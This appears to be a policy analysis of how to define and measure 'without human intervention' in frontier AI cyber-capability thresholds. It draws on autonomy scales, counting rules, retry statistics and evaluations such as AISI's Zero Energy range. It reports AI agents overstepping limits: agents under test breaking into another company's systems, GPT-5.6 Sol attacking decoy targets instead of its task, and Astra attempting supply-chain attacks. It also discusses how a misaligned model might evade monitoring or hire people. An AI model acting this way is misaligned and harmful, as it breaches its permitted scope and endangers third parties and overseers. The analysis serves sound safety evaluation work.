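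The oversight argument is about control of the AI system. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber abilities and Long-range Autonomy might bypass the monitoring and isolation that the company uses to manage every other risk. OpenAI also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can make to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. Once a model can do dangerous work alone, the developer can no longer make that claim and has to show instead that the model's values or obedience rule out the harm, that oversight would catch it, or that the model lacks the access to carry it out.

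### Two routes to harm

A dangerous model can cause harm because a malicious user directs it or because the model is misaligned and acts without being asked. "Without human intervention" means something different in each case.

With a malicious user, the phrase means that the user no longer needs helpers, which removes the checks on accomplices but not those on the user. The user still chooses the target and gives the order, so a tester can fairly supply a goal and the tools a criminal would have. The police can still trace and arrest the user, and the prospect of arrest still deters some crimes. O'Keefe et al. note that even an AI henchman would have reason to avoid offences that are easy to detect and attribute, because they could expose its principal to liability.

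When a misaligned model acts without orders, the clause on human intervention means that the model needs nobody's willing cooperation. A test may overstate this danger if it supplies accounts, tools and a target, because a model acting unasked might have to obtain these itself. It may also understate the danger if it bars the model from contacting people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how an AI agent with credit card details and access to a labour-hire platform could pay people to act for it. Read literally, the clause would not cover such an attack, because the hired people's work is human intervention even though no human directed the attack. For this danger, an assessor should ask whether anyone who understood the plan could have stopped it.

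To do harm, a misaligned model must also be inclined to do it, and a capability threshold doesn't measure inclination. After the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents under test broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a simulation with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys 56% of the time. Astra never did, although it was more capable and met the Critical threshold. Models may behave differently in real use, but the result is a reason not to treat the ability to act alone as a sign that a model will act unasked.

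The two routes also call for safeguards at different times. Refusals and access checks work against outside users, who pose a risk mainly once a model is released or stolen. A misaligned model could do damage during training, which helps explain why OpenAI's Critical tier requires safeguards during development.

### The case for the clause and the case against it

A clause that requires a model to act without a human gives testers something concrete to observe. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that several thresholds for how much a model helps attackers depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which leave developers to judge how much help is too much. Testers can more easily establish whether someone typed an instruction during a run, even if people disagree about which instructions count. The Forum also argues that concrete triggers help developers avoid adding safeguards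 too early or too late.

Drawing the line at human involvement also makes sense because societies control dangerous activity largely through the people who carry it out. Recruiting them can expose a plot, paying them costs money, and some of them refuse to take part or tell others about it. These checks don't apply to an operation that needs no one except the person who ordered it, and a misaligned model may act without anyone ordering it to. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "fundamental shift" from AI as a tool to AI as an independent operator.

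The main objection is that the clause marks the end of a gradual change. If labour is the only limit, someone who still does 1% of the work can run 100 times as many operations as before, even though the model has not met the clause. A novice may have gained all the skill an attack requires while still carrying out each step by hand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises the same objection to the High cyber level.

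Developers can reply that lower tiers exist to catch this earlier growth. OpenAI requires safeguards at High before release, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks trigger action well before risk becomes intolerable. That reply is convincing only if the lower tier covers models that assist people, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's High cyber level does, because its definition uses the word "automating". Even if it does, protections reserved for the top tier, such as a halt to development, could come after most of the added harm is already possible.

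## Deciding what counts as human involvement

An assessor has to set the rules for what counts as human involvement before any results exist. Suppose a model stops halfway through an attack, a tester types "keep going", and the model finishes. Anyone who already knows the result and has a stake in it can find a reason to count that message or to ignore it.

### Where a person can enter

A person can contribute to a run in eight places. For each, the table gives an example from a test in which a model attacks a copy of a company network, and matches it to the reasons a human might matter.

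| Place | Example | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal and target | "Get into the payroll system" | Restraint |
| Building the environment and supplying access | Writing the harness; opening an account on the network | Skill and labour |
| Steering | "Leave the mail server and try the backups" | Skill |
| Supplying expert knowledge | Explaining how the payroll software stores passwords | Skill |
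| Doing physical work | Plugging a device into an office computer | Labour and restraint |
| Approving actions | Clicking "allow" before each command | Speed, restraint and oversight |
| Checking results | Confirming that a stolen file is the right one | Skill |
| Restarting failed runs | Rebooting a frozen machine | Labour |

Every run includes at least one of the eight kinds of human involvement. Even when a misaligned model picks its own target, people built the computers it runs on and gave it some access to them. "Without human involvement" therefore always means without certain kinds of involvement, and a result is hard to interpret until the tester lists which kinds were absent.

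Checking is easy to overlook because it happens after the model has finished. If a model produces twenty candidate exploits and an expert picks out the one that works, the expert has contributed skill without sending the model a message. Testers can avoid this with an automatic check, such as a secret file that the model can read only if the attack succeeds.

Human interventions vary widely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in its coding agent, Claude Code. When Claude stopped on its own, it was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, asking for missing credentials or access in 12%, and seeking approval in 11%. When people interrupted, they were supplying technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and reacting to a model that was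 slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A single count of interventions would give equal weight to supplying a password, changing the strategy and prompting a stuck program. These proportions come from everyday software work and would differ in an attack test, but the same kinds of help could appear there.

### Scales for driving and for research tasks

Engineers have graded human involvement for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. The best-known descendant is J3016, the standard for self-driving cars. Its current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), runs from level 0, no driving automation, to level 5, where the system can drive in all conditions in which a human could.

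The middle levels differ in what the person must be ready to do. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, describes a Level 2 system as one that controls both steering and speed while the driver watches the road and is prepared to take over at any time. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while engaged, but a Level 3 user must still respond when the system signals that it needs help. A Level 4 system handles its own failures within a limited domain, such as one city's streets, so nobody has to be ready to take over.

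J3016 makes two distinctions that AI thresholds don't. SAE International (2016) excluded decisions about whether, when and where to travel from the driving task, so a car is no less automated when a passenger chooses the destination. By the same logic, a criminal's choice of victim doesn't make an attack less autonomous. The 2016 text also treated driving and recovering from a failure as separate functions, because a system may be able to do one but not the other. A model that completes every stage of an attack but can't recover from a failure resembles a Level 3 car, so an assessor should record recovery from failures separately from the other steps.

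The standard is less helpful for measuring capability because it defines levels by the role the system's design expects each party to play (SAE International, 2021). EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, an explainer for motorists, says that a Level 2 feature doesn't become Level 3 "because the driver looks away". A car might travel a hundred miles without the driver touching the controls and still be at Level 2, since the driver was supposed to be watching. A capability threshold needs to measure what the system can do without human help, whatever role its designers planned for the user.

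*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has taken it over. The scores correspond to automation levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Adds nothing | All of the task |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work in the same way as before |
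| AL2, assists | Meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve outputs |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task end to end | Little or nothing |

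The cutoff in a human-absence clause doesn't match any boundary between levels on this scale. AL5 allows "little or no human involvement", so it includes runs with a little involvement, which a strict reader would exclude. AL4 covers both correcting the model, which may take expertise, and approving its work, which may take none. An index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also uses the scale to track how much of the company's research Claude does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, describes AL5 as needing no human intervention and AL4 as leaving people only supervision. Both descriptions are stricter than Epoch AI's wording, so a task in which someone occasionally corrects the model could get a different level under the report's descriptions than under Epoch AI's.

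An AL rating describes how people currently do a task. If researchers keep correcting a model out of habit, the task stays at AL4 even if the corrections are no longer necessary. A low rating is therefore weak evidence that a model falls short of a capability threshold.

### Scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. An operator (Level 1) makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator (Level 2) shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant (Level 3) gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver (Level 4) responds only when the agent is stuck, lacks a credential or requests permission for a consequential action. An observer (Level 5) can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but can't otherwise influence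 the agent.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has a low autonomy level if its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a weak agent can run unsupervised on simple work. They criticise safety frameworks that use autonomous completion of a task as a risk threshold, because an agent that fails alone but succeeds after one simple approval poses a similar risk to an agent that needs no approval. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* nevertheless uses their levels to sort agents by risk, and requires stricter controls at higher levels. This works for deciding how to supervise a particular product, but less well for classifying a model, since another developer, or someone who stole the model, could remove the approval step.

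Anthropic's data on Claude Code illustrate the difference between design and ability. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default. New users switch to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them have moved from approving actions to watching for problems. Human involvement therefore appears to fall with experience if measured by approvals, but to rise if measured by interruptions. Anthropic treats autonomy as a product of the model, the user and the software together, and gives individual actions a comparative score from 1 to 10 without defining fixed levels.

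The same name or number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews a scale by Morris et al. in which the "consultant" at Level 2 is the AI, which works only when a person calls on it. In the scale by Feng and colleagues, the consultant at Level 3 is the user. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) uses the labels AL0 to AL4 for its own division of authority between people and AI. An assessor who writes "Level 4" or "AL4" should name the scale.

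Any score for independence also needs a statement of how hard the task was. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007), a US government guide to robots and uncrewed vehicles, measures autonomy along three axes: independence from humans, mission complexity and environmental difficulty. A model that breaks into a weakly defended device without human help may score high on independence and low on the other two axes.

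### What to count

A yes-or-no record of whether anyone intervened is the easiest measure to collect. Two people reading the harness's automatic log should nearly always agree if the rule lists the forbidden acts, but without such a list they will disagree about whether restarts and approvals count. The measure does not show how close an assisted run came to succeeding without help, because one minor intervention and fifty expert corrections are recorded the same way.

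Automated labelling can overstate human involvement. When Anthropic manually checked Claude's labels for individual actions, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes identified a human where there was none. Some transcripts contained a person's words only because the model was analysing or moderating them. These errors make a model look more dependent on people than it is, which is more dangerous for a safety threshold than the opposite error.

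Counting interventions per run takes little more effort, although the rule must specify whether three messages sent within a minute count as one intervention or three. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of successful real-world research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, excluding tasks whose outcome OpenAI could not determine. At Anthropic, the average number of interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Neither result shows how much each intervention contributed, so a reader cannot tell whether the trivial interventions at Anthropic disappeared or were the ones that remained.

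Human minutes per success are the total time people spend on all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. If people spend 60 minutes on ten runs and four succeed, the result is 15 minutes per success. This unit fits the labour argument best because it shows how many operations one person could support. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes researchers' use of time as one of its metrics for similar reasons. Measuring human minutes takes timesheets or screen recordings, and raters will agree much more readily about time spent typing than about time spent watching or thinking. The unit also counts a student's minute the same as a leading specialist's.

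The time an AI spends working is a poor substitute for the time a human spends. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls the measure an imperfect proxy, and a faster model would appear less autonomous because it finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

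The share of steps that people perform depends on what the rater calls a step. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. A typical session has about four prompts from the user, each followed by around ten actions from Claude, so counting prompts and actions instead would put the human share near 9% (4 out of 44). Raters can agree on the share only if they use the same list of steps, and writing that list for a long attack takes an expert.

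The expertise a helper needs is the most informative measure for thresholds based on skill, but also the hardest to establish. A tester has to repeat the task with helpers of different abilities, because a log records who helped but not whether someone less skilled would have sufficed. Anthropic had Claude rate users from novice to expert on the task at hand, according to how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, but the rating and the outcome came from the same transcript, so a smooth session might have made its user look more expert. Human raters would face the same problem, so they should judge expertise without seeing how the run ended.

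Raters can also agree by chance. If two people each mark 90% of actions as "no human involved" at random, they will agree on 82% of actions (0.9² + 0.1²). Two raters who agree on 90% have therefore achieved only 44% of the possible improvement over chance ((0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82)). Statisticians call this Cohen's kappa. Testers can calculate kappa on a small sample of old logs before the real test, and rewrite the rule if kappa is low.

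### Why a yes-or-no measure can jump

A long task magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has *k* steps and the model needs rescue at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of finishing without a rescue is (1 − p)^k. With 50 steps, lowering *p* from 2% to 1% raises that chance from 36% to 61%, while the average number of rescues per run falls only from 1 to 0.5. A modest improvement in the model therefore looks like a large gain in autonomy.

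The same measure may not show earlier progress. If *p* fell from 40% to 20%, the rescues in an average run would drop from 20 to 10, halving the human's work, but the chance of an unaided success would remain practically zero. An assessor who records only whether the model finished alone could see no change for several model generations and then a sudden one. Recording the number of rescues as well gives earlier warning.

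Allowing retries can change the result as much as using a better model. A model with a 36.4% chance of success per attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries (1 − (1 − 0.364)^5). At 61% per attempt, the chance rises to 99%. Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one allows a single try and the other allows five, so the definition of success should include the number of tries allowed.

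Where the model restarts after a failure also matters. A second full attempt at the 50-step task raises the chance of success from 36% to 60%. If the harness instead saves the model's progress and automatically retries each failed step once, the run fails only if both tries at a step fail. The chance of that is 0.04% per step (0.02²), so the model completes the task 98% of the time. Nobody intervenes in either case, but in the second, the person who designed the harness has removed most of the need for intervention.

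These gains depend on failures being independent. If the model lacks knowledge that the task requires, it may fail at the same step every time, and five tries will be no better than one. Testers can check this by looking at where the failed runs stopped. In a real attack, retries also cost money, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so results from five free tries in a laboratory can overstate a criminal's chances of success.

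A complete retry budget specifies how many attempts are allowed, how much computing each may use, whether each starts afresh or from saved progress, and who or what judges success. If a person reviews the results and chooses the best, that counts as human involvement in checking.

### Three counting rules

Three rules cover most reasonable readings of a human-absence clause. The strict rule allows nothing from a person after the first prompt. The no-expertise rule allows a person to send messages and do simple chores, but not to supply domain knowledge or direction. The supervised rule allows a person only to approve actions or stop the run.

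| Human act after the first prompt | Strict | No-expertise | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types "continue" | No | Yes | No |
| Restarts a frozen machine | No | Yes | No |
| Supplies a password promised in the test plan | No | Yes | No |
| Approves a proposed action | No | Yes, if a layperson could judge it | Yes |
| Suggests another target or method | No | No | No |
| Explains a technical point | No | No | No |
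| Does skilled physical work | No | No | No |

Under every rule, people may choose the goal, build the environment and supply tools beforehand, and automatic restarts within the retry budget are allowed. A run that starts with an expert's ten-page attack plan in the first prompt would satisfy even the strict rule, so a result means little unless the tester also discloses the prompt, the harness and any access provided. People must always be able to stop a dangerous test, and testers should report stopped runs separately because they don't show whether the system could have succeeded.

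A run that meets the strict rule also meets the other two, but a run can meet either the no-expertise rule or the supervised rule without meeting the other. If a tester types "continue", the run fails the supervised rule but still meets the no-expertise rule. A run in which a security specialist approves each command meets the supervised rule, but it fails the no-expertise rule if the decisions draw on specialist knowledge.

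An approver can steer an AI system without writing a word, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one plan from 1,024 (2¹⁰). Under the supervised rule, an approver should therefore reject an action only because it is unsafe or outside the agreed limits, never because it looks unlikely to work. Testers should log each rejection and the reason for it. Whether an approver has any real influence is a separate question, which matters when a company relies on that person as a safeguard.

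The choice of rule can decide a case. In a hypothetical set of 20 runs of the same attack, six succeed with no human involvement, three after approvals that any layperson could give, four after a restart or a "continue", and two after a technical hint, while five fail. The success rate is 30% under the strict rule (6 of 20), 45% under the supervised rule (9 of 20) and 65% under the no-expertise rule (13 of 20).

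The strict figure in this example is only a lower bound. The nine successful runs that received some help might have succeeded without it, so the true rate could be as high as 75%. Models often ask for things they don't need, and in Anthropic's records Claude most often stopped to offer the user a choice. To measure unaided ability, testers have to withhold help from the start and tell the model that nobody will answer, because they can't work out the figure afterwards by discounting the assisted runs.

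Feng and colleagues propose a procedure, called an assisted evaluation, that avoids this problem. The tester first sets a pass mark and runs the tasks with no help. If the agent falls short, the tester repeats them with a person giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes, recording what the person did each time. This finds the least involvement the agent needs to reach the mark. The full sequence can take five rounds, so a tester may start at the level where they expect the agent to pass and work up or down. For a human-absence clause, three rounds would be enough, one under each rule.

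Which result should count depends on the wording of the clause and the reason behind it. The strict rule fits a literal reading of "without human intervention". The no-expertise rule fits a threshold that exists because skill is scarce, and it also fits OpenAI's campaign condition, which restricts guidance. Results under the supervised rule show what a model can do for someone who only has to approve its actions. That rule also suits tests that are too dangerous to run without a person approving each consequential step, but a failure under it can't show that the model would fail with a technician available to restart it.

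## Running an unaided test in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the best-documented unaided tests, partly because a computer can often confirm the result. It usually does this by checking that the model has retrieved a secret string of characters called a flag. The tester still has to choose the targets, set the harness and budget, limit what staff may tell the model, log everything that reaches it, and have someone else verify the result.

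### Planning the run

OpenAI's exploit condition refers to real-world systems, so real software is the most convincing target. The tester attacks a copy in a closed laboratory and reports any new flaw to the software's maintainers. Until the maintainers fix it, the tester has to withhold the details that outsiders would need to repeat the test. If the model fails, the result is hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether the software contained a flaw that anyone could have found in the time allowed. A simulated network is easier to attack repeatedly under the same conditions, but if its builders plant a way in, the model only has to find a flaw that was put there deliberately.

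Besides the retry budget, the written plan should name the model version and the harness, and set limits on time and internet access. Internet access makes the test more realistic, since a criminal's model would have it, but it also lets the model look up a published solution or attack something outside the test. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's model tried to reach victims through software they depend on. A tester who allows internet access therefore needs firm limits on where the model's traffic can go, and a person who can stop the run.

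OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what human researchers normally do for an agent that searches for software flaws. They direct its actions, ask it to build on their ideas, point it at parts of the software they know well, and keep it out of dead ends. Each of these gives the agent the benefit of human skill, so the test rules should ban each by name. It also helps to limit staff to a fixed script of "continue" and "stop", so that nobody has to decide during a run whether a message amounts to a hint.

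The log should cover approvals, restarts and abandoned runs as well as messages. It should also record every change to the environment, because giving the model a different version of the target can help it as much as advice would.

To verify a result, someone who took no part in the run should repeat the attack on a fresh copy of the official release, with its normal protections on. They should also check how the model succeeded. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known flaws, gives credit only if the model retrieves a flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw. OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not reliably trace a result to its cause, and added a second agent to audit the model's work.

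### DARPA's rule against human help

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two competitions under rules of this kind. In one, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built automated systems to find and patch flaws in software. According to *Our thoughts on AIxCC’s competition format* (2024), by the competitor Trail of Bits, a system "cannot receive any human assistance" while it does this work. People could spend months building and improving a system, but could not intervene once a round began.

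The final had three exhibition rounds, in which teams could find faults in their systems, followed by one round that DARPA scored. Under DARPA's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), each system received a series of challenges, had limited time for each, and sent its answers straight to the competition's server. Team members could not review the answers first and submit only the good ones. AI developers can do the same by fixing the harness during a practice run and then starting a fresh run that nobody touches.

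DARPA also kept its rules public while it revised them. *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) is the fifth version and opens with a dated list of the sections that changed. A similar list for a model test would show whether the developer changed the definition of intervention after seeing a result.

DARPA reported that teams identified 86% of the competition's vulnerabilities in the scored round, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The organisers could calculate that percentage only because they knew which flaws were there to find, and the competition used modified versions of real software. The systems were also defending that software, so the result is little evidence of how well they could break into a hardened target.

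DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, held in 2016, shows how much human work can surround a run that is unaided in the relevant sense. *Lights, Not Las Vegas Style, August 4th, noon PDT*, a dispatch from the event, describes seven systems in their 29th round of competition "without any human intervention". An outside firm had installed the systems' power supply, and one of its electricians was taking a break in the same ballroom.

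### OpenAI's expert-led test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's own experts tested whether Astra could, without help, find and exploit zero-days in widely used, hardened software. They chose a browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and enforces its security rules. OpenAI names neither product because some systems may still be unpatched.

Astra received a goal, the source code and working builds of each target, and common research tools. It ran in OpenAI's standard Codex harness at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (other AI agents that take on parts of the work). The experts could supervise only for safety and validation, and could not offer knowledge or ideas or influence the research's direction.

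In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sealed compartment. The experts then determined that this build lacked some protections found in the official stable release, which the public uses. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the kernel test, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gives someone with limited access to a machine much greater control over it.

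The table shows how these results score under the strict, no-expertise and supervised rules. The official browser release appears twice because its score depends on whether the second request continued the first run or began a new one.

| Run | Strict | No-expertise | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, first build, 29 hours | Yes, if staff sent nothing after the prompt | Yes | Yes, if staff only approved or stopped actions |
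| Browser, official release, as the end of one 41-hour run | No | Yes, if the request gave no technical guidance | No |
| Browser, official release, as a new 12-hour run | Yes, if staff sent nothing after the request | Yes | Yes, if staff only approved or stopped actions |
| Kernel, under 12 hours | Yes, if staff sent nothing after the prompt | Yes | Yes, if staff only approved or stopped actions |

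The conditions are there because OpenAI describes "minimal human interaction besides an initial prompt", which allows for some interaction. The word "validation" is also ambiguous. It could mean checking an exploit after the run has ended, which doesn't affect the outcome, or telling the model halfway through that its exploit doesn't work, which gives it information to act on. A published message log would show how much interaction there was and which kind of validation took place.

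The experts' finding about the browser build was not itself an intervention, because they made it after Astra had finished and it could not help the model unless they shared it. The second request was an intervention if the two stages were one run, because a person sent a new instruction after the first prompt. Whether it also supplied expertise depends on its wording. A layperson could say "Now do it on the official release," but a list of the missing protections would have given Astra technical knowledge.

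The argument that the experts rescued a failed attempt is fairly weak, although it took skill to notice that the protections were missing. An attacker who tried the first exploit on the official release would have learned at once that it didn't work, and an automatic check could have given Astra the same information. The experts were also correcting a fault in the test setup, since the official release could have been the target from the start.

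Treating the second stage as a new run also creates a problem, because Astra began it with a working exploit for an easier version of the same browser. Astra had written that exploit itself, but the testers had accidentally arranged the work in order of difficulty. If Astra had faced the official release from the start, it might have needed more than 41 hours, or it might have failed. Under DARPA's format, the first 29 hours would have been an exhibition round, and only a fresh attempt on the official release would have counted. The kernel result doesn't have this problem, so it is clearer evidence that Astra can work without human help.

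The subagents don't count as human involvement under any of the rules, but they mean that a single run on these settings can contain many attempts. If each of 64 subagents followed a separate line of attack with an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 73% of the time (1 − 0.98^64). A run can also be expensive, since 64 agents working for 12 hours would use 768 agent-hours. OpenAI refers to "several" evaluations and describes two successes, but doesn't give the cost or number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

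### When the tester supplies the flaw

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. The benchmark covers 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model receives a short description, the source code, the change that fixed the problem, and the vulnerable and repaired versions. It must then turn the flaw into an exploit.

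OpenAI's clause requires a model to find zero-days as well as exploit them, but ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find them. People located and described every flaw before the run began. A perfect score satisfies even the strict rule because nobody needs to speak to the model during the run, but the prompt already contains the most important human contribution. All 41 flaws also come from one component, which OpenAI notes is not a full browser, so the score can't show that a model succeeds across many systems.

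The scoring is generous too. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts takes complete control of the component. If the attempts were independent, a model with a 50% chance of success on each would still get full credit for about 97% of the flaws (1 − 0.5^5).

Contamination (test material appearing in a model's training data) probably inflated the score as well. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a second version that uses only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days that it had not been given. The second version resolves much of the concern about memory, but the model still starts from a flaw it is given, so the two unplanned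 discoveries are more relevant to the clause than the score is.

Sandbox Bench, another internal test, is closer to what the clause describes. Astra received the source code of 22 pieces of software and had to find a way through each one. It succeeded on 10, while Sol succeeded on one. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. The targets resemble parts of OpenAI's own systems, which have further layers of protection around them, so getting through one is much easier than compromising the whole system.

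### Irregular's tests on real systems

Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial software and hardware. Each challenge in its FrontierCyber suite has a goal that a tester can verify, but no planted flaw or prepared route. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

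| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did at least slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and databases. But Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one browser challenge, the testers had switched off the sandbox that confines each page. A real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it.

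This seems to contradict OpenAI's results on the browser and the kernel. Different test conditions may partly explain this. Irregular's systems had no public internet access, while OpenAI's run had web access, up to 64 subagents and as long as 41 hours. The two organisations may also have chosen different targets, or mean different things by "hardened". An assessor can't choose between these explanations without knowing the budgets and which protections were active on each target. Irregular also doesn't say what its staff could tell the model during a run, so its results can't be scored under the three counting rules.

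Irregular also tested longer operations with CyScenarioBench, where a model has to plan a multi-stage attack and recover from its own failures. Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. The gap shows the value of retries. On narrower exercises, Astra's success rate was 100% for simulated network attacks but only 52% for evasion, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Astra had therefore improved at getting in, but not noticeably at avoiding detection.

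### The Zero Energy range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One earlier range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and requires a sequence of 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. AISI also recorded partial progress. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which would have scored zero if AISI had counted only complete successes. These earlier ranges had planted flaws arranged in a chain, and AISI acknowledged that they lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts.

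AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. It represents a company that does sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route that nobody planted.

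The models started on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no login details for it. They had to gain administrative control of the research systems and prove it by recovering a protected credential. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave them this objective and nothing else. On that description, the successful runs satisfy all three counting rules.

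GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

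The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that they could compromise a more secure network "without human help". AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

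- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, whereas a member of the public using the released model would face refusals and monitoring.
- The range had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. A median attack of 15 hours would have given such a team time to act, and Irregular's evasion results suggest that the model might have given it something to notice.
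- A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. They could therefore skip part of the attack that AISI had intended them to carry out.
- AISI turned off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, including one that guards credentials. Since the goal was to recover a credential, this might have mattered.
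- The systems' security updates dated from before September 2026, so a company with fully updated software might have been harder to attack.

AISI notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could each have improved the results. Zero Energy tested what the models could do autonomously, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

### How much a few runs can prove

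If a model succeeds on a certain kind of target with probability *p*, independently each time, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For seven failures in a row, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 35%. Zero successes in seven attempts is therefore compatible with a true success rate as high as about 35%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A much lower rate would still be useful to an attacker who could try several targets.

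The same reasoning works for an unbroken run of successes, which has probability *p*^*n*. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%. The next table gives the bounds for these and some other results. Each bound is one-sided, with a 5% risk of error in the stated direction.

| Observed successes | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 7 (Astra on Elite challenges) | Up to 35% |
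| 2 of 2 (illustration) | 22% or more |
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview on The Last Ones) | 9% or more, and up to 61% |
| 5 of 5 (illustration) | 55% or more |
| 11 of 11 (GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy) | 76% or more |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 78% or more |

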